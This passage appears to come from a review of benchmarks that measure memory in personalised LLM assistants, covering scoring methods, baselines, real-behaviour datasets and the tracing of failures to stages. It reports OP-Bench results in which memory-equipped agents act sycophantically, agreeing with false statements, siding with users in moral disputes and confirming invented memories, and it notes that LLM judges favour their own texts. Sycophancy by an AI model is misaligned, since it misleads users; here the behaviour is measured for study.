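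Test designers also choose whether the agent decides when to consult memory. In most tests, software searches the memory before every reply. An agent that has to decide for itself can fail by never searching it. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, which has a setting for each approach. Memory operations happen at fixed points in the scheduled setting, while the assistant chooses when to use them in the autonomous setting. The autonomous requests are also vaguer, so a lower score there could come from the wording or from the agent's decisions.

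The test has 20 simulated users with 25 sessions each, spread over many months and averaging about 664,000 tokens of history per user. It covers 20 applications, including email, shopping and travel. Of its 360 practical tasks, 303 require the agent to combine what it knows about the user with a way of working that the user has taught it. For example, a user might have explained how to post updates in a team chat, and later ask for one without repeating the instructions. The table gives the percentage of sessions completed successfully:

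| Memory | Actions in applications | Files and other documents | Questions about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct memories supplied | 83.9 | 77.4 | 99.3 |
| Full history | 21.5 | 30.3 | 30.7 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 15.1 | 6.5 | 22.1 |
| MemOS | 19.1 | 18.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Code's own memory | 22.4 | 22.6 | 15.7 |
| PraxisMem, the study's own system | 37.9 | 31.3 | 55.0 |

Keyword search answered six times as many questions about the user as MemOS, but did worse at both kinds of practical task. Scoring whole sessions is also much stricter than scoring each step. MemOS completed 80.3 per cent of the steps in applications but only 19.1 per cent of the sessions. These figures cover the whole test set, so they don't show how much success depends on who decides when to consult memory.

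### Choosing a scoring method

No scoring method is free of error, but the errors differ:

| Method | Suits | Known error |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Tailored advice with a few distinct versions | Agents can guess, and recognising a good reply is easier than writing one |
| Text overlap | Short factual answers | Marks down correct paraphrases |
| LLM judge | Open-ended replies | Accepts vague wrong answers and may favour its own style |
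| Human rating | Checking the other methods | Raters disagree, cost more and are not the user |
| Program check | Completed actions | Misses valid results in an unexpected form |

PERMA shows how far multiple choice can diverge from open-ended replies. Each question has eight options, which cover every combination of doing the task or not, respecting the user's preferences or not, and sounding confident or not. Human experts chose correctly 97.75 per cent of the time. In the open-ended version, a simulated user who knows the right preferences reads the agent's reply and either accepts it or explains what is wrong. The table gives percentages for four of the systems:

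| | Multiple choice, one topic | Multiple choice, several topics | First reply accepted, one topic | First reply accepted, several topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 81.1 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 30.6 |
| Memobase | 73.3 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 33.1 |
| Embedding search | 70.2 | 68.2 | 46.1 | 20.4 |
| LightMem | 65.7 | 60.5 | 53.2 | 27.4 |

When requests spanned several topics, embedding search lost only 2 points on multiple choice, but the share of its first replies that the simulated user accepted fell by more than half. It beat LightMem on every multiple-choice test but lost to it on every open-ended one. The answer options probably help by showing the model what a personalised reply would contain. But the simulated user is an LLM judge, so the open-ended scores also contain errors.

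Scoring answers by text overlap can also reverse a ranking. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) scored the same LoCoMo answers by text overlap (F1) and with an LLM judge. On multi-hop questions, the memory system MemU led MemOS by 0.7 points on F1 but trailed it by 8.4 points on the judge's scores. PERMA uses BERT-F1 to measure how similar in meaning the retrieved text is to the original conversations. Embedding search scored highest, at 0.86, because it returns the original words, but three other systems led to more accurate answers.

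LLM judges are usually checked against human raters, but human raters also make errors. On 100 AMemGym questions, two people agreed with each other 92 per cent of the time, slightly less often than either agreed with the answer key. A rater who has never met the user can check whether a meal plan contains nuts, but can only guess whether the user would enjoy it.

Program checks are the most repeatable. Their mistakes come from rules that are too narrow. For example, MERIT's program missed values that the agent had written in a different format. Program checks work best when the outcome is a definite state, such as the contents of a basket. PraxisMemBench therefore combines them with an LLM judge, which assesses whether the content suits the user.

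### Baselines that isolate memory's contribution

A score for an assistant combines what it remembers with what it can do anyway. Three baselines help to separate them: the same agent with no memory, with the full history, and with exactly the facts it needs (perfect retrieval). Suppose two invented assistants each plan dinners for many users, and a plan passes if it suits the household. The figures are percentages:

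| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 55 | 20 |
| Own memory system | 70 | 50 |
| Full history | 62 | 65 |
| Perfect retrieval | 75 | 80 |

X looks better, with 70 per cent against 50. But X usually suggests plain vegetable dishes, which suit most people by luck, so its memory adds only 15 points while Y's adds 30. If *S*₀ is the score without memory, *S* the score with the memory system and *S*\* the score with perfect retrieval, the share of the possible benefit that the memory system delivers is

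(*S* − *S*₀) / (*S*\* − *S*₀).

This comes to 15/20, or 75 per cent, for X and 30/60, or 50 per cent, for Y. X's memory system therefore achieves a larger share of its possible gain, although Y's produces a larger gain for its users. The full-history row shows that Y would do better with the full history than with its memory system, at least while the history fits in the context window. Even with perfect retrieval, a quarter of X's plans fail, which no improvement in memory would fix.

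AMemGym's memory score uses the same formula, with random guessing in place of the no-memory baseline. Its published figures imply that guessing scores about 23 per cent and that GPT-4.1-mini scores about 90 per cent when given the correct facts. Mem0's accuracy of 43.0 per cent therefore becomes a memory score of 29.6.

Random guessing can be too low a baseline, because some questions give away their answers. In the PersonaMem tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evoking User Memory*, a model with no history answered 72.7 per cent of the questions about reasons for a change of mind correctly, on the shortest version of the benchmark. For recommendations the figure was 21.8 per cent. High scores on the first kind of question say little about memory. Overall accuracy, in per cent, also depended on the length of the history:

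| Length of history | No history | Full history | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 38.5 | 61.3 | 59.1 |
| 128,000 tokens | 31.2 | 32.3 | 52.6 |
| 1 million tokens | 27.3 | Too long | 45.2 |

At 128,000 tokens, sending the entire history was barely better than sending none. On questions about how a preference had evolved, it was much worse, scoring 39.3 per cent compared with 64.2 per cent with no history.

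The full-context baseline has to use the same model as the memory system, because models differ so much in how well they handle long inputs. In PERMA's own results, GPT-4o-mini with the full history scored 78.0 per cent and beat every memory system except MemOS. In *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize*, which mostly used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the full-context baseline came last on the same benchmark.

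Perfect retrieval sets a generous upper limit, because the agent receives the right facts and also learns that they are the ones that matter, which no ordinary search can show it. In PraxisMemBench, that limit is 83.9 per cent for actions in applications, so about one session in six fails for reasons other than missing memories. Several systems succeeded in 12 to 16 per cent of these sessions, but the study's main comparison doesn't include an agent without memory, so readers can't tell whether the systems' memories contributed anything.

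### Leaks, repeated runs and cost

A no-memory baseline also detects leaks, since an agent that succeeds without memory must have guessed the answer or found it elsewhere. MERIT's leak check guards against the same problem. PERMA places some questions before the user has revealed anything relevant, so success at that point can't come from memory. Qin and colleagues check that their questions don't give away the answers. They also have an independent tester attempt each practical task with the right memories but without the reference solution, which catches tasks that are impossible or badly specified.

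Repeated runs show how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. Cheng and colleagues ran four models five times each on AMemGym, and the memory scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.0 points. Scores on smaller tests, such as MERIT, can vary much more. But repetition doesn't show how much the results depend on the choice of users. All five runs used the same 20 users, and a different 20 might have produced a different ranking of the models.

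Tests should report cost alongside accuracy, because memory systems are often used to save money. In PERMA, the full history took about 34,000 tokens per question and MemOS about 700. Search times ranged from 8.5 milliseconds for LightMem to almost 17 seconds for EverMemOS, although some systems ran locally and others through an online service. Liu and colleagues also count the words the simulated user has to type before the agent gets it right, because accuracy doesn't measure the user's effort.

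### When the right behaviour is to leave a memory unused

The tests described so far all reward an agent for using what it knows. But if the invented user asks how long to boil an egg, the agent has no reason to mention her partner's allergy. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes the difficulty as remembering enough to help without bringing up what the user considers private or forgotten.

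OP-Bench measures excessive personalisation. Hu, Long and colleagues took 20 users from LoCoMo's conversations and wrote 1,700 test items, each checked by two people, for three kinds of failure:

- **Irrelevance (418 items).** The agent brings personal details into a reply that doesn't call for them. In 100 of these items, the question resembles one of the user's interests but isn't about it.
- **Sycophancy (400 items).** The agent agrees with a false statement, takes the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of the circumstances, or confirms a memory that doesn't exist.
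- **Repetition (882 items).** The agent gives nearly the same reply to different questions about one of the user's interests.

An LLM scores irrelevance and sycophancy. For repetition, a program converts the replies into embeddings, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair and subtracts the average from 1. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher scores mean less excessive personalisation:

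| | No memory | Embedding search | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant topic | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 |
| Misleadingly similar topic | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| False statement | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| Moral dispute | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 44.4 |
| Invented memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 54.7 |

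Across six models, adding memory lowered the average score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. Systems that build summaries and profiles of the user tended to do worse than plain search. Scores fell partly because memory systems return something for almost every question, even when nothing stored is relevant. The models then gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made useful personalisation worse.

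The irrelevance results are the most convincing, because the right behaviour is clear and the same model almost always got it right without memory. Repetition is harder to interpret, because a vegetarian who asks several questions about cooking should get vegetarian answers each time, and those answers will resemble one another. Mem0's results also need caution, because it may not have been working properly. It answered 6.1 per cent of LoCoMo's questions correctly in this study, compared with 68.4 per cent in its developer's own test with the same model.

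An agent with no memory easily gets the best score on OP-Bench, so the result means little on its own. Hu, Long and colleagues therefore pair OP-Bench with LoCoMo. MemOS had the best LoCoMo score of the four memory systems, 77.9 per cent, and one of the two worst OP-Bench averages with GPT-4o-mini. A developer who looked only at LoCoMo's recall scores would choose MemOS and miss its poor OP-Bench result.

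Other benchmarks test for both errors together. RPEval labels each preference as one to ignore, to take into account or to let dominate the reply, and StratMem-Bench sorts memories into required, supportive and irrelevant. *MemCalib* (2026) covers health, coding and general assistance. It sets a target for how much each statement within a longer block of memory should influence the reply, and scores over-use and under-use separately. For the June dinner plan, the allergy should rule out some dishes, while the user's old habit of eating salmon on Fridays should have no effect. An agent that ignores its memory would therefore fail, as would one that uses everything it retrieves.

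## Testing memory against what real users later did

A tester can take the right answers from what a real person later did, such as the product she bought next or the rating she gave it, instead of inventing both the user and the answers. The tester holds back the end of the person's record, gives the agent the rest as history and asks it to predict the missing part.

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to seven tasks. In three, the model predicts which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a viewer gave a film, or how many stars a customer gave a product. In the other four, it writes a short text in a person's style (a news headline, a research paper title, an email subject line or a reworded tweet). The model receives a few items from the person's earlier record, and a program compares its output with what the person chose or wrote.

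Some of these tasks depend on the person's history much more than others. When a small trained model was given items retrieved from that history, its accuracy at picking the cited paper rose from 51.8 to 73.4 per cent, but its average error in predicting ratings fell only from 0.275 to 0.246 stars. The rating task supplies the customer's review, so a model can usually guess the rating from the text.

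LaMP is still in use. *Less Is Personal* (2026), for example, tests on six of its seven tasks. But LaMP's records are short, averaging 16 to 287 items depending on the task, and each comes from one kind of activity.

### MemoryCD's data and tasks

MemoryCD, by Zhang and colleagues, uses much longer records from Amazon Reviews 2023, a public collection, covering 12 product domains. It includes only heavy reviewers, with at least 50 reviews in Beauty and 1,000 in Books. The 89 users in Books have reviewed 1,552 products on average. Histories range from about 11,000 tokens in Beauty to 314,000 in Movies & TV.

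Each user's three most recent reviews serve as test cases, which gives between 75 and 384 cases per domain. The model or memory system works from the earlier reviews and performs four tasks:

| Task | What the model receives besides the history | What it has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Rating prediction | A product | A whole number of stars from 1 to 5 |
| Item ranking | A list of products | The same list, with the likeliest purchase first |
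| Review summarisation | A product, the user's rating and her full review | A title of 3 to 10 words |
| Review generation | A product and the user's rating | The review |

In the single-domain setting, the history and the test cases come from the same domain. In the cross-domain setting, the history comes from Books, Electronics and Personal Care, and the test cases come from Home & Kitchen. The cross-domain setting has 323 users who are active in all four domains.

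### Scoring the predictions

Two measures score the predicted ratings. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average number of stars by which a prediction misses the user's actual rating. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. If the model predicts 5 and 4 stars and the user gave 5 and 2, MAE is 1 and RMSE is about 1.41.

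For rankings, the benchmark uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure that Järvelin and Kekäläinen published in 2002. It rewards a list for placing relevant items near the top. If *rel*ᵢ is the relevance of the item in position *i*, then

DCG@*k* = Σ *rel*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1), summed over the first *k* positions, and

NDCG@*k* = DCG@*k* / (the DCG@*k* of the best possible order).

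*BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which later reran part of the benchmark, describes each list as containing one product from the user's real record and a number of others. The real product has a relevance of 1 and the rest 0, so the best possible DCG is 1. Suppose the invented user bought a rice cooker. NDCG@3 is 1 if the agent ranks it first, 1/log₂3 (about 0.63) if second, 0.5 if third, and 0 if lower. NDCG@1 is the share of lists in which the agent ranks the real product first.

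ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 score titles and reviews by word overlap with the user's own text. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, allowing gaps, and BLEU-1 counts the single words they share.

### Results within one domain

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models with the full history in the prompt, then compared six memory methods, using mainly GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, so the scores do not show how current models perform. GPT-5 was generally best at ratings and rankings, and Gemini at writing titles and reviews.

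The table shows GPT-5's results in Electronics. The method labeled "LoCoMo" is the embedding search from the LoCoMo paper, not that paper's question set. ReadAgent compresses stretches of history into short gists and looks up the original when needed, and MemoryBank keeps a running profile of the user.

| Memory method | Rating error (MAE, lower is better) | Ranking (NDCG@1) | Title (ROUGE-L) | Review (ROUGE-L) |
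|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | **0.289** | 0.443 | 0.182 | 0.123 |
| Embedding search ("LoCoMo") | 0.327 | **0.797** | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| Mem0 | 0.354 | 0.646 | **0.209** | 0.133 |
| ReadAgent | 0.378 | 0.545 | 0.203 | 0.132 |
| MemoryBank | 0.341 | 0.663 | 0.201 | **0.143** |
| A-Mem | 0.325 | 0.504 | 0.198 | 0.132 |

A different memory system performs best on each task, and the results also differ between domains. In Home & Kitchen, A-Mem had the lowest rating error with all three models.

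Many of the differences are small. In Books, GPT-5 predicted ratings best from the full history, with an MAE of 0.330, but A-Mem had an MAE of 0.337 and the same RMSE. Over 267 test cases, their total absolute errors differ by only about two stars. Each MAE has a standard error of roughly 0.03 even if the cases are treated as independent, and they are not quite independent because each user supplies three. Zhang and colleagues ran each evaluation once, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

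### What the search results say about retrieval

The ranking gains are too large to be noise. With GPT-5, embedding search raised NDCG@1 from 0.443 to 0.797 in Electronics, from 0.446 to 0.824 in Home & Kitchen, and from 0.315 to 0.823 in Personal Care. It was the best ranking method for all three models in all three domains.

Retrieval matters more for this task than criticism of retrieval-only tests might suggest. The full history contained everything the search could return, so the gain came from selecting part of it. Shoppers often buy similar things again, so when a search finds last year's printer cartridges, the model can easily spot cartridges among the candidates. If it has to read hundreds of reviews instead, it may miss that earlier purchase.

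The results still support the weaker claim that a retrieval score is insufficient. In the same three domains, search slightly increased GPT-5's and Gemini's rating errors and slightly reduced Claude's. Predicting a user's rating may depend on weak hints throughout their history, which a search for a few similar products leaves out. No one could label this evidence in advance, so Recall@*k* cannot be calculated.

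Readers have reason to be cautious about the size of the ranking gain until they check how the benchmark's software builds the search query. A query describing all the candidates is fair, but one describing only the product the user actually bought would return similar purchases and give away the answer.

### Using memories from other domains

In the cross-domain setting, the history contains no kitchen products, so there is much less for search to find. GPT-5's NDCG@1 was 0.179 with the full history and 0.214 with embedding search, compared with 0.824 for search over Home & Kitchen's own history. The two settings have different users, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

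Rating predictions transferred better across product categories. GPT-5's error in predicting Home & Kitchen ratings was 0.43 stars with no history and 0.30 with the users' Electronics reviews. Claude's error fell from 0.9 to 0.55. Book reviews helped little. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what electronics and kitchen products have in common, since someone who cares about durability in headphones probably cares about it in a kettle.

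A simpler explanation is that the review history shows how generously a user rates. Someone who gives nearly everything five stars will probably give a kettle five stars too. If so, book reviews should also have helped, unless people judge books and appliances by different standards. Giving the model only each user's average Electronics rating would distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-5's rating error was higher with the review history from all three domains in the prompt (0.354) than with Electronics alone. A-Mem, which organises the reviews into linked notes, reduced the error to 0.316. This is some evidence that consolidation helps when much of the history is irrelevant.

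### Three judges and their own texts

Each LLM judge's preference for its own titles is one reason why the benchmark scores text by word overlap instead. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini also judged one another's full reviews. The table gives their average scores out of 10, and its last column leaves out the score that each model gave itself:

| Text written by | GPT-5 as judge | Claude as judge | Gemini as judge | Average | Average from the other two |
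|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Titles** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.43 | 5.20 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.4 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.60 | 5.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.7 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 5.80 | 5.65 |
| **Reviews** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.13 | 3.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.10 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.53 | 4.40 |

The bias also appears in reviews, although Claude scored Gemini's reviews as highly as its own. Zhang and colleagues conclude that averaging the judges' scores effectively reduces the bias, because the averages rank the models in the same order as word overlap does.

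For reviews, the judges' ranking matches the word-overlap ranking only because GPT-5 gave its own work a 4.6, which puts it 0.03 points ahead of Claude. Without the scores that models gave their own work, Claude moves ahead and the rankings no longer match. This comparison is imperfect too, because a different pair of judges then scores each model.

Agreement with word overlap is also a low standard because, as Salemi and colleagues point out, such measures take no account of the user.

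### Simple averages as a missing baseline

An MAE of 0.289 is hard to judge without knowing how well a trivial method would do. For a user who gives 80% of products five stars and the rest four, always predicting five stars produces an MAE of 0.2. None of the six methods that MemoryCD compares simply predicts the user's average rating.

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, tested such averages on 1,000 cases from the Amazon review data. The user's average past rating and the product's average rating matched or beat the LLM-based methods they compared, on both MAE and RMSE. GPT-5 may well beat an average, but MemoryCD's results do not show that it does.

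Tan and colleagues designed a test that removes both shortcuts. It groups people who bought the same product at about the same time and asks the model to rank them by how much they liked it relative to their usual rating. If two people each give a kettle four stars, but one averages 4.8 and the other 3.2, the first is disappointed and the second pleased. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true orders, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The best of 19 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 0.18. Those models are now old, but the test also showed that low MAE and RMSE were poor signs that a model understood a person's preferences.

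In 2026, Wang and colleagues reran four of MemoryCD's domains and its cross-domain setting with newer Qwen models. They added simple baselines, including a template that a program fills in with the user's usual categories and prices. Every method had to produce its memory before seeing the test question, unlike the search in MemoryCD. The table gives cross-domain results for two models that read memories written by Qwen3-32B. The ranking score is the share of lists with the right product in the top ten.

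| Memory | Ranking, Qwen3-32B | Ranking, Qwen3.6-35B | Rating error (MAE), Qwen3-32B | Rating error (MAE), Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent reviews, up to 8,000 tokens | 0.589 | 0.483 | 0.447 | 0.512 |
| Template, no LLM | 0.661 | 0.512 | 0.901 | 1.463 |
| Mem0 | 0.596 | 0.476 | 0.817 | 1.198 |
| A-Mem | 0.665 | 0.524 | 0.930 | 1.047 |
| LightMem | 0.635 | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.678 |
| BehaviorMem, the study's own system | 0.661 | 0.563 | 0.598 | 0.756 |

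A short extract of recent reviews predicted ratings better than any memory system did. The extract covers only a small part of most histories, so the models probably needed little more than a sample of the user's ratings. In the rankings, the template matched BehaviorMem with one reader and fell 5 points behind with the other.

A-Mem had the lowest rating error of the methods tested with GPT-5 in the original cross-domain test, but here its error was about twice that of using the raw reviews. The reader model received A-Mem's generated descriptions and keywords without the original notes, so it may never have received the star ratings. Two results reported for "A-Mem" can therefore come from quite different systems.

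### Whether a review measures satisfaction

Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing memory methods are "far from user satisfaction". Their data cannot show this directly, because the users in the benchmark never interacted with an assistant. They rated products they had chosen themselves. If a user gives a rice cooker two stars because it arrived dented, an agent that predicts four stars has made an error, but the error did not affect the user. An agent could also predict a user's ratings perfectly and still give unhelpful advice.

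The other tasks are no closer to satisfaction:

- **Ranking.** The wrong answers are products the user did not review. Tan and colleagues object to this practice because she may never have seen them, and might have liked one of them better than what she bought.
- **Summarisation.** The model receives the full review and the rating, so it can write a sensible title with no memory at all. The history can add little except the user's style.
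- **Generation.** The task rewards imitating how someone writes, which few people ask of an assistant. The model also can't know what went wrong with a particular product unless the history happens to suggest it.

The test also omits parts of the memory lifecycle. Users' tastes can change over the years, but users never correct a memory or ask the system to delete one. Nearly everything in the history is a product review, so the system never has to pick out a fact mentioned in passing, such as an allergy that comes up in a conversation about trains.

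Someone who has reviewed more than 500 electronic products is also not a typical shopper, and a method that works well with such a rich record may not work for a person with 20 purchases. Models may also have seen some of the reviews in training, since they are public. Salemi and colleagues raised this problem for LaMP, and built its email task from a restricted collection partly to avoid it.

MemoryCD's advantage is that its correct answers come from real people who had no part in the test, and no one tells the agent which of their habits matter. It is a good test of whether memory helps predict behaviour, a narrower question than whether memory helps the user.

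### Other records of real behaviour

Later benchmarks use records that don't depend on someone deciding to write a review. Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark from the activity of 1,194 shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, over more than three years. The memory system processes the activity in batches. After each batch, a model reads the memory and predicts which product categories on a list will interest the shopper next. The list has three wrong categories for every right one, so guessing finds 25 per cent of the right ones.

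The first set of questions covers familiar categories and closely related ones, and the second covers areas that the shopper has rarely or never visited. When Qwen3.7-Plus read the raw record of recent activity, it found 69.4 per cent of the right categories in the first set and 48.4 per cent in the second. With BehaviorMem, it found 65.0 and 48.3 per cent from less than a third of the text, and with Mem0 it found 44.4 and 42.1 per cent. Summarising therefore saved money but did not improve the predictions. Clicks are also a biased measure, because a shopper can only click on what the site shows her.

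*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) combines real and generated data. It starts from real people's social media activity, in which almost 64 per cent of the recorded events are skipped posts. It then infers a persona from this activity and generates a digital life to match. This allows a wider range of tasks, but the inferred persona may be wrong.

*BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses real-money decisions from 2,000 accounts on a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of future events. Without any history, the baseline correctly predicted which side an account would end up on 53.1 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4 reached 70.8 per cent with the account's recent trades and 73.2 per cent with a written profile of the trader. Recent trades worked better than the profile for predicting whether the next trade would be a purchase or a sale, with 75.4 per cent accuracy compared with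 69.1 per cent.

So a consolidated profile helped with a trader's settled position, while the raw record helped with the next move. But the accounts are anonymous, and some may be run by programs. Yang and colleagues ended their dataset at the end of 2025 because trading rose sharply the following month, possibly due to automation.

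## Finding which stage failed

The main objection to end-to-end tests is that they give one result for a process with five stages. If the invented user's dinner plan includes walnut pesto, the plan alone doesn't show which stage failed, and each fault needs a different repair. Even if the plan contains no nuts, the agent may not have used its memory.

A no-memory baseline partly answers the objection, but it shows only the average effect of memory. If an agent passes 55 per cent of tasks without memory and 70 per cent with it, a tester can't tell from this comparison which successes came from memory, or why the other 30 per cent of tasks failed. To find out, the tester has to look at what each stage passes to the next.

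### Tracing one wrong answer

A tester who can see the system's records can follow the allergy from the conversation to the reply and find the first point at which it disappears. For the pesto, the checks might go like this:

| Check | What settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user disclose the allergy? | The transcripts | Yes, in the May session about trains |
| Did the system store it? | A copy of the store from just after that session | Yes, as "partner has a nut allergy" |
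| Was the stored version still correct? | A copy of the store from just before the June request | No, a merge had left only "household eats vegetarian" |
| Did retrieval supply it? | The text in the model's prompt | No, only the merged note |
| Did the model use what it received? | The plan itself, and a second run with the allergy in the prompt | Yes, since walnut pesto is vegetarian |

The fault began in consolidation. A tester who looked only at the prompt would probably have blamed retrieval, and one who checked the store only in May would have found nothing wrong.

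The tester can confirm the diagnosis by restoring the original entry and repeating the June request. If the new plan has no nuts, the merge caused the failure. If it still includes the pesto, a later stage also has a fault, which the merge had masked.

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 467 wrong answers about conversations that included images. It replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the agent then answered correctly. This traced 394 of the failures to a stage. Of these, 34 per cent began in retrieval, 18 per cent in writing, 10 per cent in updating and 38 per cent in answering. The agent used a small model (4 billion parameters), so a stronger one would probably make fewer answering errors.

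One rerun is not enough, because a model's answers also change by chance. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues planted known errors in the memory, and the agent then gave 267 wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. Restoring only the altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55, about a fifth of the total, were chance changes or also occurred after an edit that only reordered sentences.

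An agent in use has no answer key, so it cannot run the checks in the same way. It also cannot assume that the records it cites are correct. In one example, an agent had labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani and later cited that record to support a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the agent work backwards from its answer to the retrieved records, the rest of the store and earlier versions of each record. The agent can accept a diagnosis only if it finds supporting evidence in its memory.

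### How MEMAUDIT recovers hidden traits

*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores what is in the memory instead of what the agent does with it. The benchmark, first posted as MEMPROBE, has 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden traits: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past events, five beliefs about themselves and five preferences about how an assistant should help.

For each trait, an LLM writes a request for ordinary help that should lead the user to reveal the trait. For example, one user has good practical knowledge of local roads, and he asks for help choosing the order of a couple of stops to avoid a bad route. A second LLM, which sees only the request and the general type of trait, tries to guess which trait the request is meant to reveal. If the wording gives the trait away, another LLM rewrites the request.

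The simulated user then works through the 31 requests with the assistant, in conversations of up to 25 turns. The assistant keeps its memory from one request to the next but never receives the list of traits. Afterwards, a separate model, the reader, tries to reconstruct each trait twice, first from the whole memory store and then from only the five entries that the system returns for a standard query, such as "What best describes the user's geographic_knowledge?". An LLM judge compares each reconstruction with the hidden trait and scores it 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The final score weights the five types of trait equally.

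A trait that the reader can recover from the whole store but not from the five entries points to a retrieval failure. The table gives the main results:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from whole store | Recovery from top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.94% | 0 | – |
| Verbatim turns | 99.94% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | 99.94% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.87% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.94% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

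Mem-T uses a model trained to manage its own store. It wrote an average of 471 entries of about 1,000 characters each, which in most cases didn't fit in the reader's context window. Its whole-store score therefore doesn't measure what Mem-T stored.

Task success can measure memory if the tasks require it. In MERIT, the needed fact existed only in earlier sessions, and an agent without memory completed none of the probes. Ma and colleagues conclude that task success is not enough to measure memory, which is true of their tasks because the user supplies whatever the assistant needs during the conversation.

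The verbatim system is the most informative case because it discards nothing, so errors in writing to memory cannot explain why the reader scores only 0.624 from its store. Either the user never revealed the trait, the reader failed to infer it, or the judge marked down a good answer. A-Mem and Mem0 score almost the same from the whole store, so rewriting the conversations seems to have lowered their scores very little on this test.

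Limiting the reader to five entries lowered scores more, by 0.07 to 0.14 for the three systems whose stores fitted. Ma and colleagues recommend turning raw evidence into compact statements about the user that a search can find. A-Mem's lead in the top-five condition supports this, but Mem0 also writes compact statements and does worse than verbatim storage. The comparison between Mem0 and verbatim storage is uneven, because five Mem0 entries contain about 1,000 characters and five verbatim turns contain about 3,400.

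The standard query may also make retrieval look worse than it would be in use. For the user who knew the local roads, all three stores contained enough about his routes to score 0.75, but all three scored 0 when only the top five search results were used. A-Mem's search, for example, returned remarks about the tone of messages to customers. A real request about a delivery would have shared more words with the stored routes.

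### Which traits were hardest to recover

The ranking of trait types was similar for all three systems:

| Type of trait | A-Mem, whole store | A-Mem, top five | Verbatim, whole store | Verbatim, top five | Mem0, whole store | Mem0, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences about help | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Skills | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
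| Beliefs about oneself | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Past events | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

In almost any conversation, users say how they want to be helped, such as by asking for something shorter. But a past event may come up only once, and the hidden trait is often what the event meant to the user. For example, one student had realised that asking questions helps more than pretending to understand. In the conversation, the student wants help with a confusing worksheet and likes one suggested phrase: "I don't have to know it yet. I just have to find it." No reconstruction from a whole store scored above 0.25.

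Ma and colleagues treat this as a failure to record what the event meant, but a careful human reader might not have guessed the hidden trait from that remark either.

### How MEMAUDIT assigns blame

When a trait scores below 0.75, an LLM looks for the cause in three steps. It first decides whether the request could have brought out the trait. If so, it reads the conversation to see whether the user revealed enough to infer the trait. If the user did not, it decides whether the assistant never approached the topic or the user held back. The low score counts as a memory failure only if the user revealed enough to infer the trait.

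| | Recovered | Memory failure | Unsuitable request | Assistant never approached it | User held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem, whole store | 950 | 500 | 45 | 51 | 4 |
| A-Mem, top five | 769 | 578 | 49 | 114 | 40 |
| Verbatim, whole store | 982 | 481 | 43 | 41 | 3 |
| Verbatim, top five | 682 | 666 | 56 | 107 | 39 |
| Mem0, whole store | 961 | 494 | 44 | 46 | 5 |
| Mem0, top five | 628 | 687 | 55 | 132 | 48 |

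Both rows for A-Mem describe the same conversations, but the number of traits whose low scores are attributed to the assistant or the user rises from 55 to 154. This is because the LLM examines only traits that scored badly, and reads only the conversation designed for each one. When the user revealed a trait in a different conversation, a reader with the whole store can still find it, and the LLM then has no low score to examine. If retrieval misses the trait, the LLM finds nothing in the one conversation it reads and attributes the low score to the assistant or the user. So most of the extra cases are probably retrieval failures.

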